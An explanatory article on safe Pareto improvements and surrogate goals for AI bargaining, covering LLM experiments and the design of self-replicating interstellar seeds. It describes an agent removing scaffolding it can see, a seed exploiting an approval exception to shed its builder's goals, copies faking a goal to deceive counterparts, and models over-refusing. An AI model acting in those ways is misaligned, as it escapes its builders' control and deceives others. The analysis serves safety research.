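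Surrogate goals may offer another way, which Oesterheld calls decision factorization. The agent adopts the surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment, so that whoever sets its demands later has something to lose from threats against the surrogate. DiGiovanni hopes that this would also make verification easier. A party could give its AI a surrogate goal and hand all the bargaining over to it. Counterparts would then need to check only that the goal had changed, and the party wouldn't have to prove what it would have demanded in other circumstances. Researchers don't yet know whether this removes the need for the other assumptions.

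### Kovařík's bandits

DiGiovanni connects foreknowledge independence with an objection by Vojtěch Kovařík, a researcher who worked on SPIs with CLR funding. Kovařík argues that the usual framing is unrealistic because it requires everyone to act, outside the conflict, as if SPIs didn't exist. He imagines a fairy who arrives after the players have sent out their representatives and offers a contract that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. Because the players never suspected that she existed, none of them chose a more aggressive representative in the hope of meeting her.

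He uses a merchant's caravan and some bandits to illustrate what happens without the fairy. The caravan earns 10, and each side spends 1 on food. If armed bandits attack and the caravan gives in, goods worth 2 get trampled and the sides split the rest, leaving each with 3. If the caravan resists, each side gets −2. Under an SPI, the bandits would leave their weapons at home and the caravan would respond as if they were armed. Nothing would get trampled, and each side would get 4. But if the caravan resists unarmed bandits, it keeps everything.

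| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The first number in each cell is the merchant's payoff. A merchant who knows that the bandits will come unarmed does best to tell the caravan to resist, and the bandits lose less against a resisting caravan if they come unarmed. The only equilibrium is therefore that the bandits come unarmed and the caravan resists, which gives the bandits −1, compared with 3 without an SPI. If merchants can see or predict the bandits' choice, the bandits do better by keeping their weapons, so the SPI never gets used, although both sides would prefer 4 to 3.

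Kovařík adds that the merchant needn't intend any of this. Once bandits stop carrying weapons, merchants who copy whatever earned the most may end up with more stubborn caravans without planning to, and the bandits would find the change hard to detect. He sees how an agent could commit to treating unarmed bandits like armed ones, but has much less idea how it could commit to resisting only as often as it would have if nobody had thought of SPIs. That second commitment might be more feasible for a single very powerful AI.

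A party might also refuse an SPI to look tough. If two lineages expect to meet at many stars, turning down a good offer at the first could persuade the other side to offer better terms at the second. Kovařík thinks this is quite likely when the parties don't know each other's payoffs and meet repeatedly. Two seeds that meet only once don't have this reason to refuse. The 2024 paper leaves open what a party reveals by offering to renegotiate when it moves first.

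Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer already knew about the main requirement and that it is less unrealistic than Kovařík suggests. An agent that modifies itself immediately will make all its later decisions with the modified goals, so the old goals cannot distort them. It can also work in an isolated interaction. For example, two parties could each send a lawyer to negotiate and sign a contract that pays the lawyers according to the altered payoffs. If a client then begged the lawyer to be more stubborn, the lawyer would have a financial reason to refuse. Oesterheld conceded that a client might hire a more aggressive lawyer in the first place, but he doubted that clients could easily tell which lawyers are aggressive.

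He also replied to the SPI selection problem, arguing that in some games, including the kind that inspired surrogate goals, every SPI that the parties can't improve any further makes one terrible outcome much less bad. The parties must still bargain over which of these SPIs to adopt, but whichever one they settle on removes most of the harm.

Kovařík still expects SPIs to work in some settings and fail in others. He guesses, at about 75%, that they will turn out to be a new form of things people already do informally, with similar benefits and limits. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often parties can isolate a conflict from the decisions around it. Oesterheld grants that planning to give an AI surrogate goals in 20 years would be a problem if the plan changed many of his other decisions in the meantime. A builder preparing a launch is in that situation if it knows about SPIs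 while still choosing the seed's AI, weapons and demands.

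## Have surrogate goals been tested in AI agents?

The first experiments on surrogate goals appeared in April 2026, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Maxime Riché, Filip Sondej, Jesse Clifton and Vincent Conitzer, who knew of no earlier ones. They tried to make language models respond to a surrogate threat exactly as they would to an ordinary one, a property called concession equivalence. They did not test whether a threatener would then choose the surrogate threat, which is what would protect the agent's owner.

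### Threats to burn money

The surrogate goal was to stop threateners from burning their own money. Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 scenarios, each with a background story that could continue with any of three threats. In one story, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to pay a large fee for a listing in its online directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, at a stated cost to ScamCo. The surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of ScamCo's own money. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore with or without the surrogate goal. GPT-4 drafted the scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most.

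The model can only give in or refuse. Its answers vary, so the researchers asked each question 20 times and counted how often it gave in.

The researchers first had to change how the models normally responded to threats. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, and such an agent treats ordinary and surrogate threats alike even without a surrogate goal. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore instructed every model to ignore silly or empty threats and to give in to highly effective ones.

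The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were several generations old when the paper came out. Newer models might follow the simpler instructions better.

### Prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning

The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 exactly like one spending $1,000 to harm the user. The prompt also gave short examples of surrogate threats and told the model to disregard the surrogate goal in every other situation.

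Scaffolding is ordinary code that calls a model several times and passes the results along. The researchers' version has three steps:

1. The model reads the scenario and decides whether someone is threatening to burn their own banknotes unless they get what they want.
2. If so, the model rewrites the scenario so that the threatener spends the same amount on a more natural threat.
3. The model reads the rewritten scenario and decides whether to give in.

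Each step is a separate conversation, so nothing in the third step shows the model that the original threat was a surrogate. If the model were told that carrying out the threat would hurt nobody, it might be less likely to give in. If the first two steps worked perfectly, the responses to both kinds of threat would match automatically. In a variant, the researchers also trained GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting.

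Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples. The researchers took answers to ordinary threats and trained GPT-3.5 to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats. In David's case, the model would learn to respond to a threat to burn money with reasoning written about rumours. The researchers found that this worked surprisingly well, even though the mismatch could have confused the model. They trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. GPT-3.5 did better when trained on its own answers than on those of GPT-4, a more powerful model.

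### How close the match was

For each scenario, let *p*₀ be the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat, and *p*₁ the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The score is the average of (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² over all scenarios, so a perfect match scores 0.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a probability, so identical behaviour can look different. If a model gave in to both threats half the time, the squared difference between two samples of 20 would average 0.025, the same as a real gap of about 16 percentage points would give without noise. The researchers subtract an estimate of this noise, so a very good match can score below zero.

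Fine-tuning scored best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The gap between the simple prompt and the other two is more reliable than the small gap between fine-tuning and the three-step method. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. With the three-step method, that model refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced answers, so the two methods can't be cleanly compared on the same model.

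Oesterheld and colleagues note that a score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. Even a gap that small could be too large. In the earlier example, if the seed gave in to surrogate threats 67% of the time instead of 70%, the threatener would go back to ordinary threats unless the surrogate threat lowered its payoff by less than about 0.64, instead of 0.9. If the seed gave in too often, the threatener would keep using the surrogate but could extort more. The score is the same for errors in either direction.

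It can also hide a large error. A model that matched perfectly in 100 scenarios and was off by 32 percentage points in the remaining one would still score 0.001, and a threatener who could choose the scenario would look for that one.

### Side effects

A surrogate goal should not change the rest of an agent's behaviour. Fine-tuning and the three-step method barely changed models' responses to ordinary threats, while the simple prompt changed them substantially. On pointless threats, the three-step method did well with every model and fine-tuning generally did well, but the simple prompt's results varied by model.

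The researchers then tested 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. In some, the fire would be an accident, and in others someone plans to burn the money, often as performance art. An agent that applied its new goal too broadly might waste resources trying to stop the artist. The last column below gives the approximate change in how often the models acted to save the money.

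| Method | Match on surrogate threats | Change when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, immediate answer | Poor | Over 10 points |
| Simple prompt, reasoning first | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points (with the simple prompt added) |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step method has small side effects because, if the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model answers the original question. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the new behaviour can spread to other situations. The researchers favour the three-step method overall.

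Fine-tuning and the three-step method each had at most a very small effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse, mostly because the model refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4. The prompt also lowered a few models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

Finally, the researchers checked whether the methods changed the models' agreement with statements expressing 22 attitudes and goals, and found little or no change. This is weak evidence, because the models often refused to answer, which left only 197 of 2,200 statements usable. None of those 197 came from the set about wanting to acquire wealth, which a goal about money seems especially likely to affect.

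### Threats without an obvious equivalent

In all 101 scenarios, the surrogate threat has a clear ordinary equivalent, and the target can only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that real conflicts are often messier. An ordinary threat against one party might draw in a third party that burning money would not affect. A target might also fight back, for instance by answering negative advertisements with positive ones, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning banknotes would be.

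In such cases researchers don't know what behaviour to train for or how to score it. They suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from an agent with surrogate threats, compared with ordinary ones. That would be a better test for seeds too, since a seed under attack could fortify, retreat, counterattack or call for help from its copies.

### Do models rule out safe Pareto improvements?

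In these experiments, people had already designed the surrogate goal. CLR is also studying what models do when left to reason about bargaining themselves. DiGiovanni's research agenda proposes testing whether models make or recommend commitments that would prevent an SPI later, including when a user asks for such a commitment. Other tests would check whether a model

- suggests an SPI where one would clearly help;
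- correctly answers questions about what an SPI is, after reading a definition;
- reasons soundly about why other parties might accept or refuse one;
- knows which questions about SPIs experts still dispute;
- looks for relevant information before making a high-stakes commitment.

It can be hard to tell whether a model that refuses an SPI has made a mistake, because there are sometimes good reasons to refuse. For instance, a model might reasonably refuse because it can't check whether its counterpart makes higher demands of those who take part. But a model is wrong if it has read the definition and still says that an SPI can leave one party worse off than its original strategy would.

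DiGiovanni wants to look for unambiguous failures of the second kind. He would also count it as a failure when a model commits without considering alternatives, provided it had clear reason to consider them and enough time and tools to do so. He focuses on narrow failures partly because trying to change a model's bargaining more broadly could have large, harmful side effects. Deciding what counts as a failure is still partly a matter of judgement, and *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives only a "rough sense" of what is unambiguously bad.

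The work is at an early stage. The agenda mentions a preliminary example of a failure but gives no failure rates. It proposes starting with simple chats, then testing negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then running more realistic simulations. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the center's researchers have since posted a brief report on their first evaluations, which examined whether models were willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. It adds that a shortage of staff time was holding the work back.

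Even a well-documented failure might be weak evidence of typical behaviour. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that unambiguous failures will appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how well results from current models will apply to future ones.

CLR's evidence on how well models reason about SPIs is anecdotal, as stated in the agenda. DiGiovanni reported in April 2026 that CLR had found current models "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs", even with substantial context, although they helped with some tasks. He added that the number of such tasks might soon grow quite quickly.

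CLR is building a benchmark to replace this impression with measurements. One planned task is to find where a document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs", which is easy to do with participation and foreknowledge independence. Other tasks include separating important objections from superficially plausible ones, and finding and fixing errors in theoretical claims. For now, CLR plans to use the benchmark internally and not give it to AI companies as a training target.

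### From short scenarios to a seed

Applying these results to seeds is an inference. Encouragingly, a model can carry out a surrogate-goal policy without understanding the theory if people break the task into simple steps, so the builder of a frozen seed could do the hard reasoning before launch. A flexible seed that had to invent or judge an SPI at contact would need the kind of reasoning that CLR's researchers found weak in today's models. Anyone able to launch a seed would presumably have far better AI, so this weakness may not last.

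The experiments relied on researchers correcting the models along the way. Some models took "burning money" to mean wasting it, so they gave in to pointless threats. The researchers noticed this by reading the models' reasoning, and rewrote the prompt. A builder could find and fix such mistakes in simulated encounters before launch, but perhaps not afterwards.

The threats were also fixed text, and no threatener adapted after seeing the model's answer. A counterpart that met many copies of one seed could try variations until it found a threat that the first step missed or the second step mistranslated. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model only on scenarios where carrying out the ordinary threat would be immoral and tested it on the rest. That is a useful check, but all the scenarios came from the same collection of human disputes, and a stranger's threats could differ much more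 from the training data.

The scenarios also made the second step fairly easy. In most of them, the model can estimate the threat's cost in dollars and draw on background knowledge of what people do with that much money when they want to hurt someone. A seed meeting a stranger would lack that background.

Scaffolding also works partly because the model cannot see it. A seed that could read its own code would find the step that turns a harmless threat into a harmful one. It might then conclude that its builder loses nothing if it refuses, and remove that step. The experiments could not reveal this problem because each decision came from a fresh conversation with a model that could not see the surrounding code.

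## Can a safe Pareto improvement be built into a seed before launch?

Nobody has published a design for a seed that carries a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Everything below about seeds is an inference from research on AI agents and from engineering proposals for self-replicating machines. These inferences assume that a builder can give an AI a chosen goal, which the experiments on language models only approximated in short scenarios.

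A builder could give a seed a surrogate goal, a renegotiation clause or both. The surrogate goal is harder to install well because its effect depends on when the builder installs it.

### The goal before the demand

DiGiovanni writes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment, so that whoever sets the demand has something to lose from threats against the surrogate.

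Suppose a system is worth 100 to the builder. The seed can claim half, which the counterpart is sure to accept, or 60%, which the counterpart accepts nine times in ten. If the counterpart refuses, the seed gets nothing and the counterpart carries out a threat. An ordinary threat does 60 worth of damage elsewhere. A surrogate threat does no damage the builder cares about, but a seed with the surrogate goal still counts it as a loss of 60.

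| Who chooses the demand | Average from claiming 50% | Average from claiming 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A builder that plans no surrogate goal | 50 | 48 |
| A builder that will add a surrogate goal afterwards | 50 | 54 |
| A seed that already has the surrogate goal | 50 | 48 |

Only the builder in the middle row claims 60%. Its expected gain depends on counterparts threatening the surrogate. But they now face a more demanding seed than they would without a surrogate goal, so they have a reason to punish the change by threatening the real goal. A counterpart that can't read the goal makes the ordinary threat anyway. Against such counterparts, the builder averages 48 instead of 50, and one meeting in ten ends with real damage.

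Installing the surrogate goal first doesn't settle the matter, because the builder still knows about it when choosing the seed's weapons and armour, training its AI and deciding which version to launch. DiGiovanni lists as an open question which bargaining decisions developers need to leave to successors that have surrogate goals. For a seed, the cautious answer is to leave it any decision that would change what a counterpart can get from the seed.

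A builder that expects threats to fall on the surrogate might save mass by giving the seed thinner armour. In the earlier worked example, the threatener switched to the surrogate threat because it cost 0.9 to carry out and the ordinary threat cost 1. If thinner armour lowers the cost of the ordinary threat to 0.8, the threatener switches back. So the builder should protect the seed as though it had no surrogate goal.

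Choosing among candidates can also undo the benefit of the right order. Suppose a builder trains ten AIs that all have the surrogate goal, and each has a 10% chance of turning out unusually stubborn. If the builder launches the most stubborn one, there is about a 65% chance that the seed is unusually stubborn, although no AI in the group has broken any rule. The builder could avoid this by promising to launch the first candidate that passes tests unrelated to bargaining, but counterparts would have trouble checking that the builder kept the promise.

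This order need not slow a builder down much in a commitment race. Fixing a demand early is an advantage in the race, but installing a surrogate goal doesn't require choosing a demand. Once the builder has found a good surrogate goal, which is the slow part, they can install it and let the seed's AI choose its demand the same day.

### Rules that block the change later

DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways an earlier choice can prevent the use of an SPI. In incentive lock-out, the choice removes the parties' reasons to take part, as when a builder first fixes an inflated demand. In implementation lock-out, the choice leaves an agent unable to adopt the SPI.

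DiGiovanni gives an example of implementation lock-out. Some developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals worry that their AI might drift towards goals they didn't intend, so they forbid it to change its values without human approval. Then a war between AIs kills all the humans. The AI may still face threats from other AIs, but it can't adopt a surrogate goal because nobody is left to approve one. DiGiovanni suggests that the developers could have avoided this, at very little risk, by making an exception for surrogate goals when checking with humans is impossible.

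A seed can end up in the same position without any war, because distance is enough. Its builder has good reasons to impose such a rule, including the danger of forged orders. But DiGiovanni's wording would not quite work for a seed. A distant seed *can* ask its builder for approval, but the counterpart may act long before the answer arrives. The exception has to refer to time. A builder might write:

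*The seed may not change its goals without an approval signed by its builder. It may add a surrogate goal without approval if:*

1. *a question to the builder and its reply would take longer than the seed can expect to have before a counterpart acts;*
2. *the outcome that the new goal tells the seed to prevent appears on the builder's list of worthless outcomes, or passes the builder's written test for one;*
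3. *every existing goal keeps its content and its weight relative to the others;*
4. *the seed adds the goal before it makes any demand of that counterpart, and gives in to threats against the new goal as often as it would to equally credible threats against the old ones;*
5. *the seed reports the change to its builder and its copies.*

Condition 1 is riskier for a distant seed than in DiGiovanni's case, where developers would normally be available and their AI would rarely use the exception. A distant seed meets the condition almost all the time, and one that reasons badly, or wants to be rid of its goals, could describe many changes as surrogate goals. Conditions 2 and 3 limit the damage. A counterpart could also exploit condition 1 by setting a one-day deadline and then proposing a surrogate goal that it can attack with few resources. Condition 4 rules out such a goal if the seed correctly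 judges what threats the counterpart could otherwise have made.

Condition 4 also means that the exception can't help a seed launched with its demand already fixed, since the surrogate goal would come after the demand. Such a seed needs its surrogate goal at launch. A flexible seed should probably have one at launch too, with the exception as a backup in case the installed goal turns out to be useless, for instance because the counterpart can't threaten it.

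Other safety rules could accidentally prevent SPIs. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, propose several layers of protection against runaway copying by machines that would build industry on the Moon. One layer fixes the weights of each machine's neural network so that it can't learn. Another lets the machines receive messages from one another but not send any. Both make sense for lunar robots, but on a seed, fixed weights could prevent the AI from adopting a new goal or working out an unfamiliar SPI. A seed with no transmitter couldn't show a counterpart its code or exchange the moves of a token game. Ellery and Eiben already face a mild version of this problem, because they want to forbid learning but need to adjust the weights to correct for small differences between manufactured circuits.

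DiGiovanni hopes to turn examples like these into a checklist of simple risk factors that AIs and people could consult before committing to anything. The checklist would be less useful, he says, if most of the risk came from commitment races in general or from simply not knowing about SPIs. He also suggests that AI companies put good material about SPIs in their training data. A seed's builder could do the same while adding little mass, since all of the seed's data would weigh no more than a few grams.

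A builder could also commit its seed without realizing it. DiGiovanni counts changes to an AI's values or decision theory (its method of choosing actions) as commitments. If a builder gives its seed no bargaining rules but locks in a decision theory that never yields to threats, the builder has made one of the strongest commitments available.

### What the counterpart would have to read

When a seed meets a counterpart, an SPI protects the seed only if the counterpart can check enough about it, and how much is enough depends on the seed's policy. A fixed demand requires the least checking, because the counterpart has to confirm only what the seed demands and that it can't back down.

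A renegotiation clause needs far more, because each side has to work through the other's default and, to be sure of participation independence, know how the other would have responded to a refusal of the SPI. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* assumes that players can read each other's code exactly, that they can check whether a program follows a given template, and that they take part in this kind of game at all. The paper leaves relaxing all these assumptions to future work. The last assumption matters for seeds that are strangers to each other, because they would have to agree to open their code before they could renegotiate. A seed might refuse because its code would also reveal how often it gives in to threats.

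A surrogate goal may require less checking if, as DiGiovanni hopes, counterparts have to verify only the change of goal once the AI does all the bargaining. The reasoning is roughly that a seed with a surrogate goal and no fixed demand chooses its demand at contact, and that it has the same reason for restraint whether a threat targets the surrogate or its original goals, because either threat, if carried out, would be bad by its own values. The counterpart would check facts about the seed as it is now: that it has the goal, that the goal has the right weight and that nothing else in the seed sets the demand.

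DiGiovanni leaves the question open, and there are reasons to doubt that the saving is large. A threatener still needs to estimate how often the seed would give in to each kind of threat, which means predicting behavior the seed hasn't shown. In the earlier worked example, the surrogate threat was the better choice only if the seed gave in to it at least 69.2% of the time. An estimate might be enough, though, whereas the renegotiation program needs a proof. But finding a goal inside a neural network may be harder than running a short program, and showing that nothing else sets the demand means searching the entire machine for a hidden rule.

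Distance makes one part of this easier. A person on Earth who delegates bargaining to an AI with a surrogate goal can overrule it later. A builder 90 light-years away can't do this during a negotiation, so the counterpart is dealing with the seed alone, unless an order sent before contact arrives just in time. To prevent that, the seed would have to ignore any order to raise its demands. It also has a reason to ignore orders to lower them, because they could be forged.

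The seed also has to show that the code it displays is the code it runs. Even if builders can make an AI's goals as transparent as Baumann hoped, a seed could transmit one program and run another. A rival might be able to check by inspecting the seed's hardware, but the seed would have to risk letting it that close. Alternatively, the two seeds could use local material to build a small new agent, to a design both had checked, and let it divide the system. This agent would resemble the subagents with auditable instructions that DiGiovanni gives as an example of a credible commitment. Each seed would then need assurance that the other would obey the new agent.

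A builder could offer evidence about the order of its decisions by broadcasting a cryptographic hash of its surrogate goal first, and the hash of any demand years later. A hash is a short number that anyone can calculate from a file, and nobody can practically find another file that gives the same number. A counterpart that had recorded both messages could check that the seed's files match them and that the goal's hash came first. But the builder could have made the decisions privately in the opposite order, so the messages would prove only when it announced them. Strangers who weren't listening would have no record of the messages.

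### Keeping the goal through storage and copying

A surrogate goal is useless if the seed has lost it by the time of contact, but simple decay in storage seems manageable. Finnveden estimated how long a stored bit would last using an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. At that rate, a single bit has only a 0.4% chance of staying unchanged for a billion years. He proposes storing several copies of each bit and resetting them to the majority value once a day.

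With three copies, an error requires two of them to flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² ≈ 7 × 10⁻²².

Over a billion years this adds up to about one chance in four billion for each bit. A one-gigabyte policy has eight billion bits, so about two of them would still go wrong. With five copies of each bit, the expected number of errors is about 10⁻¹⁰ by the same arithmetic.

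These figures depend on the daily reset, but the probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's proposal coast inert. At 0.99c, a trip of seven million light-years takes about a million years on board. Without resets, about one in every 180 bits would flip on the way. Three copies would then leave roughly 700,000 errors in the gigabyte, and it would take about 15 to bring the expected number of errors below 0.0001. Memory is light, so the seed could carry 15 copies. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, though, and one cosmic ray can damage neighbouring cells, so the builder would have to scatter the copies. Finnveden notes that storage built for stability could be much more reliable than ordinary memory. Radiation in flight could raise the error rate.

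Copying adds more chances for error. To prevent evolution, Ellery and Eiben recommend error detection and correction coding, which adds extra bits to a file so that a machine can find and repair mistakes. They hold that any machine that copies its own instructions is otherwise subject to Darwinian selection. Their other main safeguards are kill switches that cut off a central supply of scarce materials, such as salt from Earth. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, notes that of the two, only error correction would suit an interstellar probe.

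That paper adds a limit on the number of generations, modelled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes that get shorter each time a cell divides, until the cell stops dividing. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes Ellery's explanation of the machine version. The memory that holds the instructions begins with a tail of blank memory cells. The copier starts one memory cell further along each time, so each generation loses one blank cell, and the length of the tail sets the number of generations.

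Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three generations of seeds could settle a galaxy, so a seed's tail could be very short, which would limit how far the policy could drift. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle expected that self-copying machines would probably wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies, even without a deliberate limit.

Ellery warns that counters of this kind are vulnerable to "cancerous runaway". Cancer cells keep dividing because they rebuild their telomeres. A seed whose counter fails would likewise keep copying after its relatives had stopped. Its descendants could eventually outnumber those of its relatives and would inherit any other errors it had. The counter therefore needs the same error correction as the goal.

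Error correction also protects only the file, and a seed that learns might come to interpret the same file differently. If the seed's AI reads its goals from a separate file, the builder can protect that file and let the rest of the AI learn. If the goals and the reasoning share the same neural-network weights, as they seem to in today's language models, learning can change both. The builder could then freeze the weights, but, as before, the seed couldn't adopt an SPI its builder didn't foresee.

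### What competition between copies would favour

If some copies lose the surrogate goal despite these precautions, competition affects how many later copies lack it. The goal doesn't help a seed mine or make copies. Suppose that keeping it visible and intact uses enough energy that a seed makes about 1% fewer copies per generation. The share of seeds without the goal then grows as follows.

| Generations of copying | Gain of seeds without the goal, relative to seeds with it |
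|---|---|
| 3 | 3% |
| 13 | 14% |
| 100 | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 times |

Ellery and Eiben's lunar design reaches about two million machines in 13 generations, with two offspring per machine. So competition has little time to remove the surrogate goal from a lineage that settles a galaxy in three generations and builds its local industry in a dozen or so more. A lineage that copies itself for thousands of generations probably loses the goal, unless something favours keeping it.

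Threats might help the surrogate goal persist as seeds copy themselves. In the earlier worked example, the builder lost 5.1 on average when the counterpart made ordinary threats and 2.1 when it made surrogate threats. Where threats are common and counterparts can read a seed's goals, seeds that still have the surrogate goal keep more resources and can make more copies than seeds that have lost it.

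But a third kind of seed would do better than either. It only appears to have the goal, so it attracts surrogate threats, but it never gives in to them and loses nothing. In the worked example, with a surrogate threat that costs 0.9, the threatener makes that threat only if it is about 98.9% sure that the goal is real. If it can't tell the seeds of a lineage apart, one fake in 90 is enough to make it return to ordinary threats, and the honest seeds lose their protection too.

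Competition would therefore favour fakes until there were enough of them to ruin the arrangement for the whole lineage. Two measures might prevent this. Counterparts could check each seed separately instead of relying on the lineage's reputation, which would remove the advantage of faking. Or each seed could refuse to finish any copy whose policy doesn't match its own, bit for bit. The second measure is ordinary error correction applied to the seed's offspring, and it works as long as the checking mechanism fails much less often than the policy does.

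### Five ways to launch

The next table compares five launch policies using the Chicken payoffs from earlier, where "Dare" is the fixed demand. It assumes that the counterparts have no SPIs of their own, that a flexible seed gives way to a seed frozen on Dare, and that two flexible seeds share the system.

| Launch policy | What it needs | Payoff against a seed frozen on Dare | Payoff against a flexible seed | Main risk |
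|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed demand | A demand the counterpart can see and believe | −9 | 5 | War with every seed like itself |
| Fixed demand with a renegotiation clause | A counterpart with a matching clause, and code both can read | −9 | 5 | The clause makes Dare look safer, so builders launch more of it |
| Surrogate goal with open bargaining | The goal installed first, and a counterpart that can read and threaten it | 1 | 3 | Copies lose or fake the goal, or a bad match makes extortion cheap |
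| No bargaining commitments | An AI that can bargain well without help | 1 | 3 | Failed threats do real harm |
| Delayed launch | Rivals that also wait, or a much faster seed | Depends on the policy chosen later | Depends on the policy chosen later | Lost territory, and rivals that commit first |

Neither the clause nor the surrogate goal changes any payoff against a seed that lacks SPIs and is frozen on Dare. The clause works only if another builder has put a similar clause in their seed.

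The surrogate goal requires less of other builders, which seems to be its main advantage when the counterpart is a stranger. A flexible counterpart can threaten a surrogate goal even if its builder never heard of SPIs, as long as the seed can show the counterpart that the goal is real. The table doesn't show this benefit because Chicken includes no separate threats. In the worked example, the surrogate goal cut the builder's average loss by 3 whenever the counterpart switched.

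The seed with no bargaining commitments is more promising than its row suggests, because it could adopt a surrogate goal at contact, before making any demand. Its builder wouldn't need to guess in advance what a stranger could threaten. But its AI would have to invent the goal and prove the change quickly, especially if the stranger were travelling at nearly the speed of light. DiGiovanni also warns that parties may implement SPIs only after conflicts have begun, even when nothing has locked SPIs out.

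A builder could also combine the policies by giving a seed a surrogate goal, open bargaining and a way to judge renegotiation templates, so that it could accept the template of any counterpart that offered one. This looks like the best available design for a builder that doesn't trust its guesses about counterparts. But the seed would still give way to every seed frozen on Dare, and so reward the other seed's builder, unless it sometimes refused, as Yudkowsky suggested.

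### Waiting before launch

A builder could delay the launch until researchers know more. Researchers don't yet know whether a surrogate goal can work without proof of what an agent would have done in other circumstances, or whether counterparts will insist on foreknowledge independence. No one has tested whether a threatener would switch to threatening a surrogate goal. A mistake on any of these points might spread to every system the seeds settle, and a correction might never catch up.

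If there are no rivals, there is little to lose by waiting. At the rate Ord gives for how fast the affectable universe shrinks, a 1,000-year delay loses about one part in 5.5 million of the reachable volume. A later seed may also be faster.

Rivals change this. Suppose two builders live *D* light-years apart and their seeds travel at speed *v*, as a fraction of the speed of light. If one launches *T* years after the other, its seeds arrive first only at systems on the line between them that are closer to it than

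(*D* − *vT*) / 2.

If two builders are 1,000 light-years apart and their seeds travel at 0.99c, a 100-year delay by one builder moves the border between them from 500 to about 450 light-years from the late builder's home. If the delay reaches about 1,010 years, the other builder's seeds arrive at that home. For builders a billion light-years apart, a 100-year delay also moves the border by about 50 light-years, which hardly matters at that distance.

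For rivals on the same planet, *D* is practically zero, so the builder that launches first reaches every system first unless the other's seeds are faster. Suppose the early builder's seeds travel at 0.9c and the late builder waits ten years to launch at 0.99c. The late seeds overtake the early ones about 99 light-years from home, and the early builder gets every system nearer than that.

So a builder can wait fairly safely if its only counterparts are distant strangers, but waiting is riskiest when it has rivals at home. Those rivals can also agree to wait together, though. They might use a shared register that keeps commitments revocable for a while, as in the boomerang protocol, so that nobody gains by announcing a demand during that time.

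A late builder may also have to respond to demands that others have already made. If it can see that a rival has launched seeds frozen on Dare, its own seeds do best to swerve, and it gets 1 at each meeting where it might have got 3 or 5. DiGiovanni raises the possibility that a party could lock out SPIs just by committing too late, if it turns out to be harder to give parties a reason to use SPIs when one side moves first. But a late builder can read whatever its rival has published and write a renegotiation clause to match.

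If only careful builders wait, the builders that worry least about war launch first, and their seeds settle the nearest systems. By the time the careful builders launch, a larger share of the seeds they can meet will have fixed demands that nobody examined closely. This is the strongest reason against a builder delaying alone, though it is weaker for a builder with no rivals nearby.

A builder could launch a seed on time but delay the commitment. The seed would carry a surrogate goal, no fixed demand and a secure way to accept later updates, such as a better surrogate goal or a new renegotiation template. Updates would soon reach a slow seed, but a fast seed on a short trip would have to rely on what it left with, unless it stopped to build industry first.

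The seed would have to accept updates that change how it avoids harm and refuse updates that change what it demands. Otherwise, someone who forged an update could order it to surrender, or its builder could lock it into Dare once it was too late for anyone to respond. The drawback is that a seed that isn't locked into Dare gets 3 instead of 5 from each flexible counterpart. Whether to accept that loss depends on the same guesses about counterparts that determine whether locking in Dare is worthwhile, and a builder that waits for better guesses about distant counterparts may never get them.
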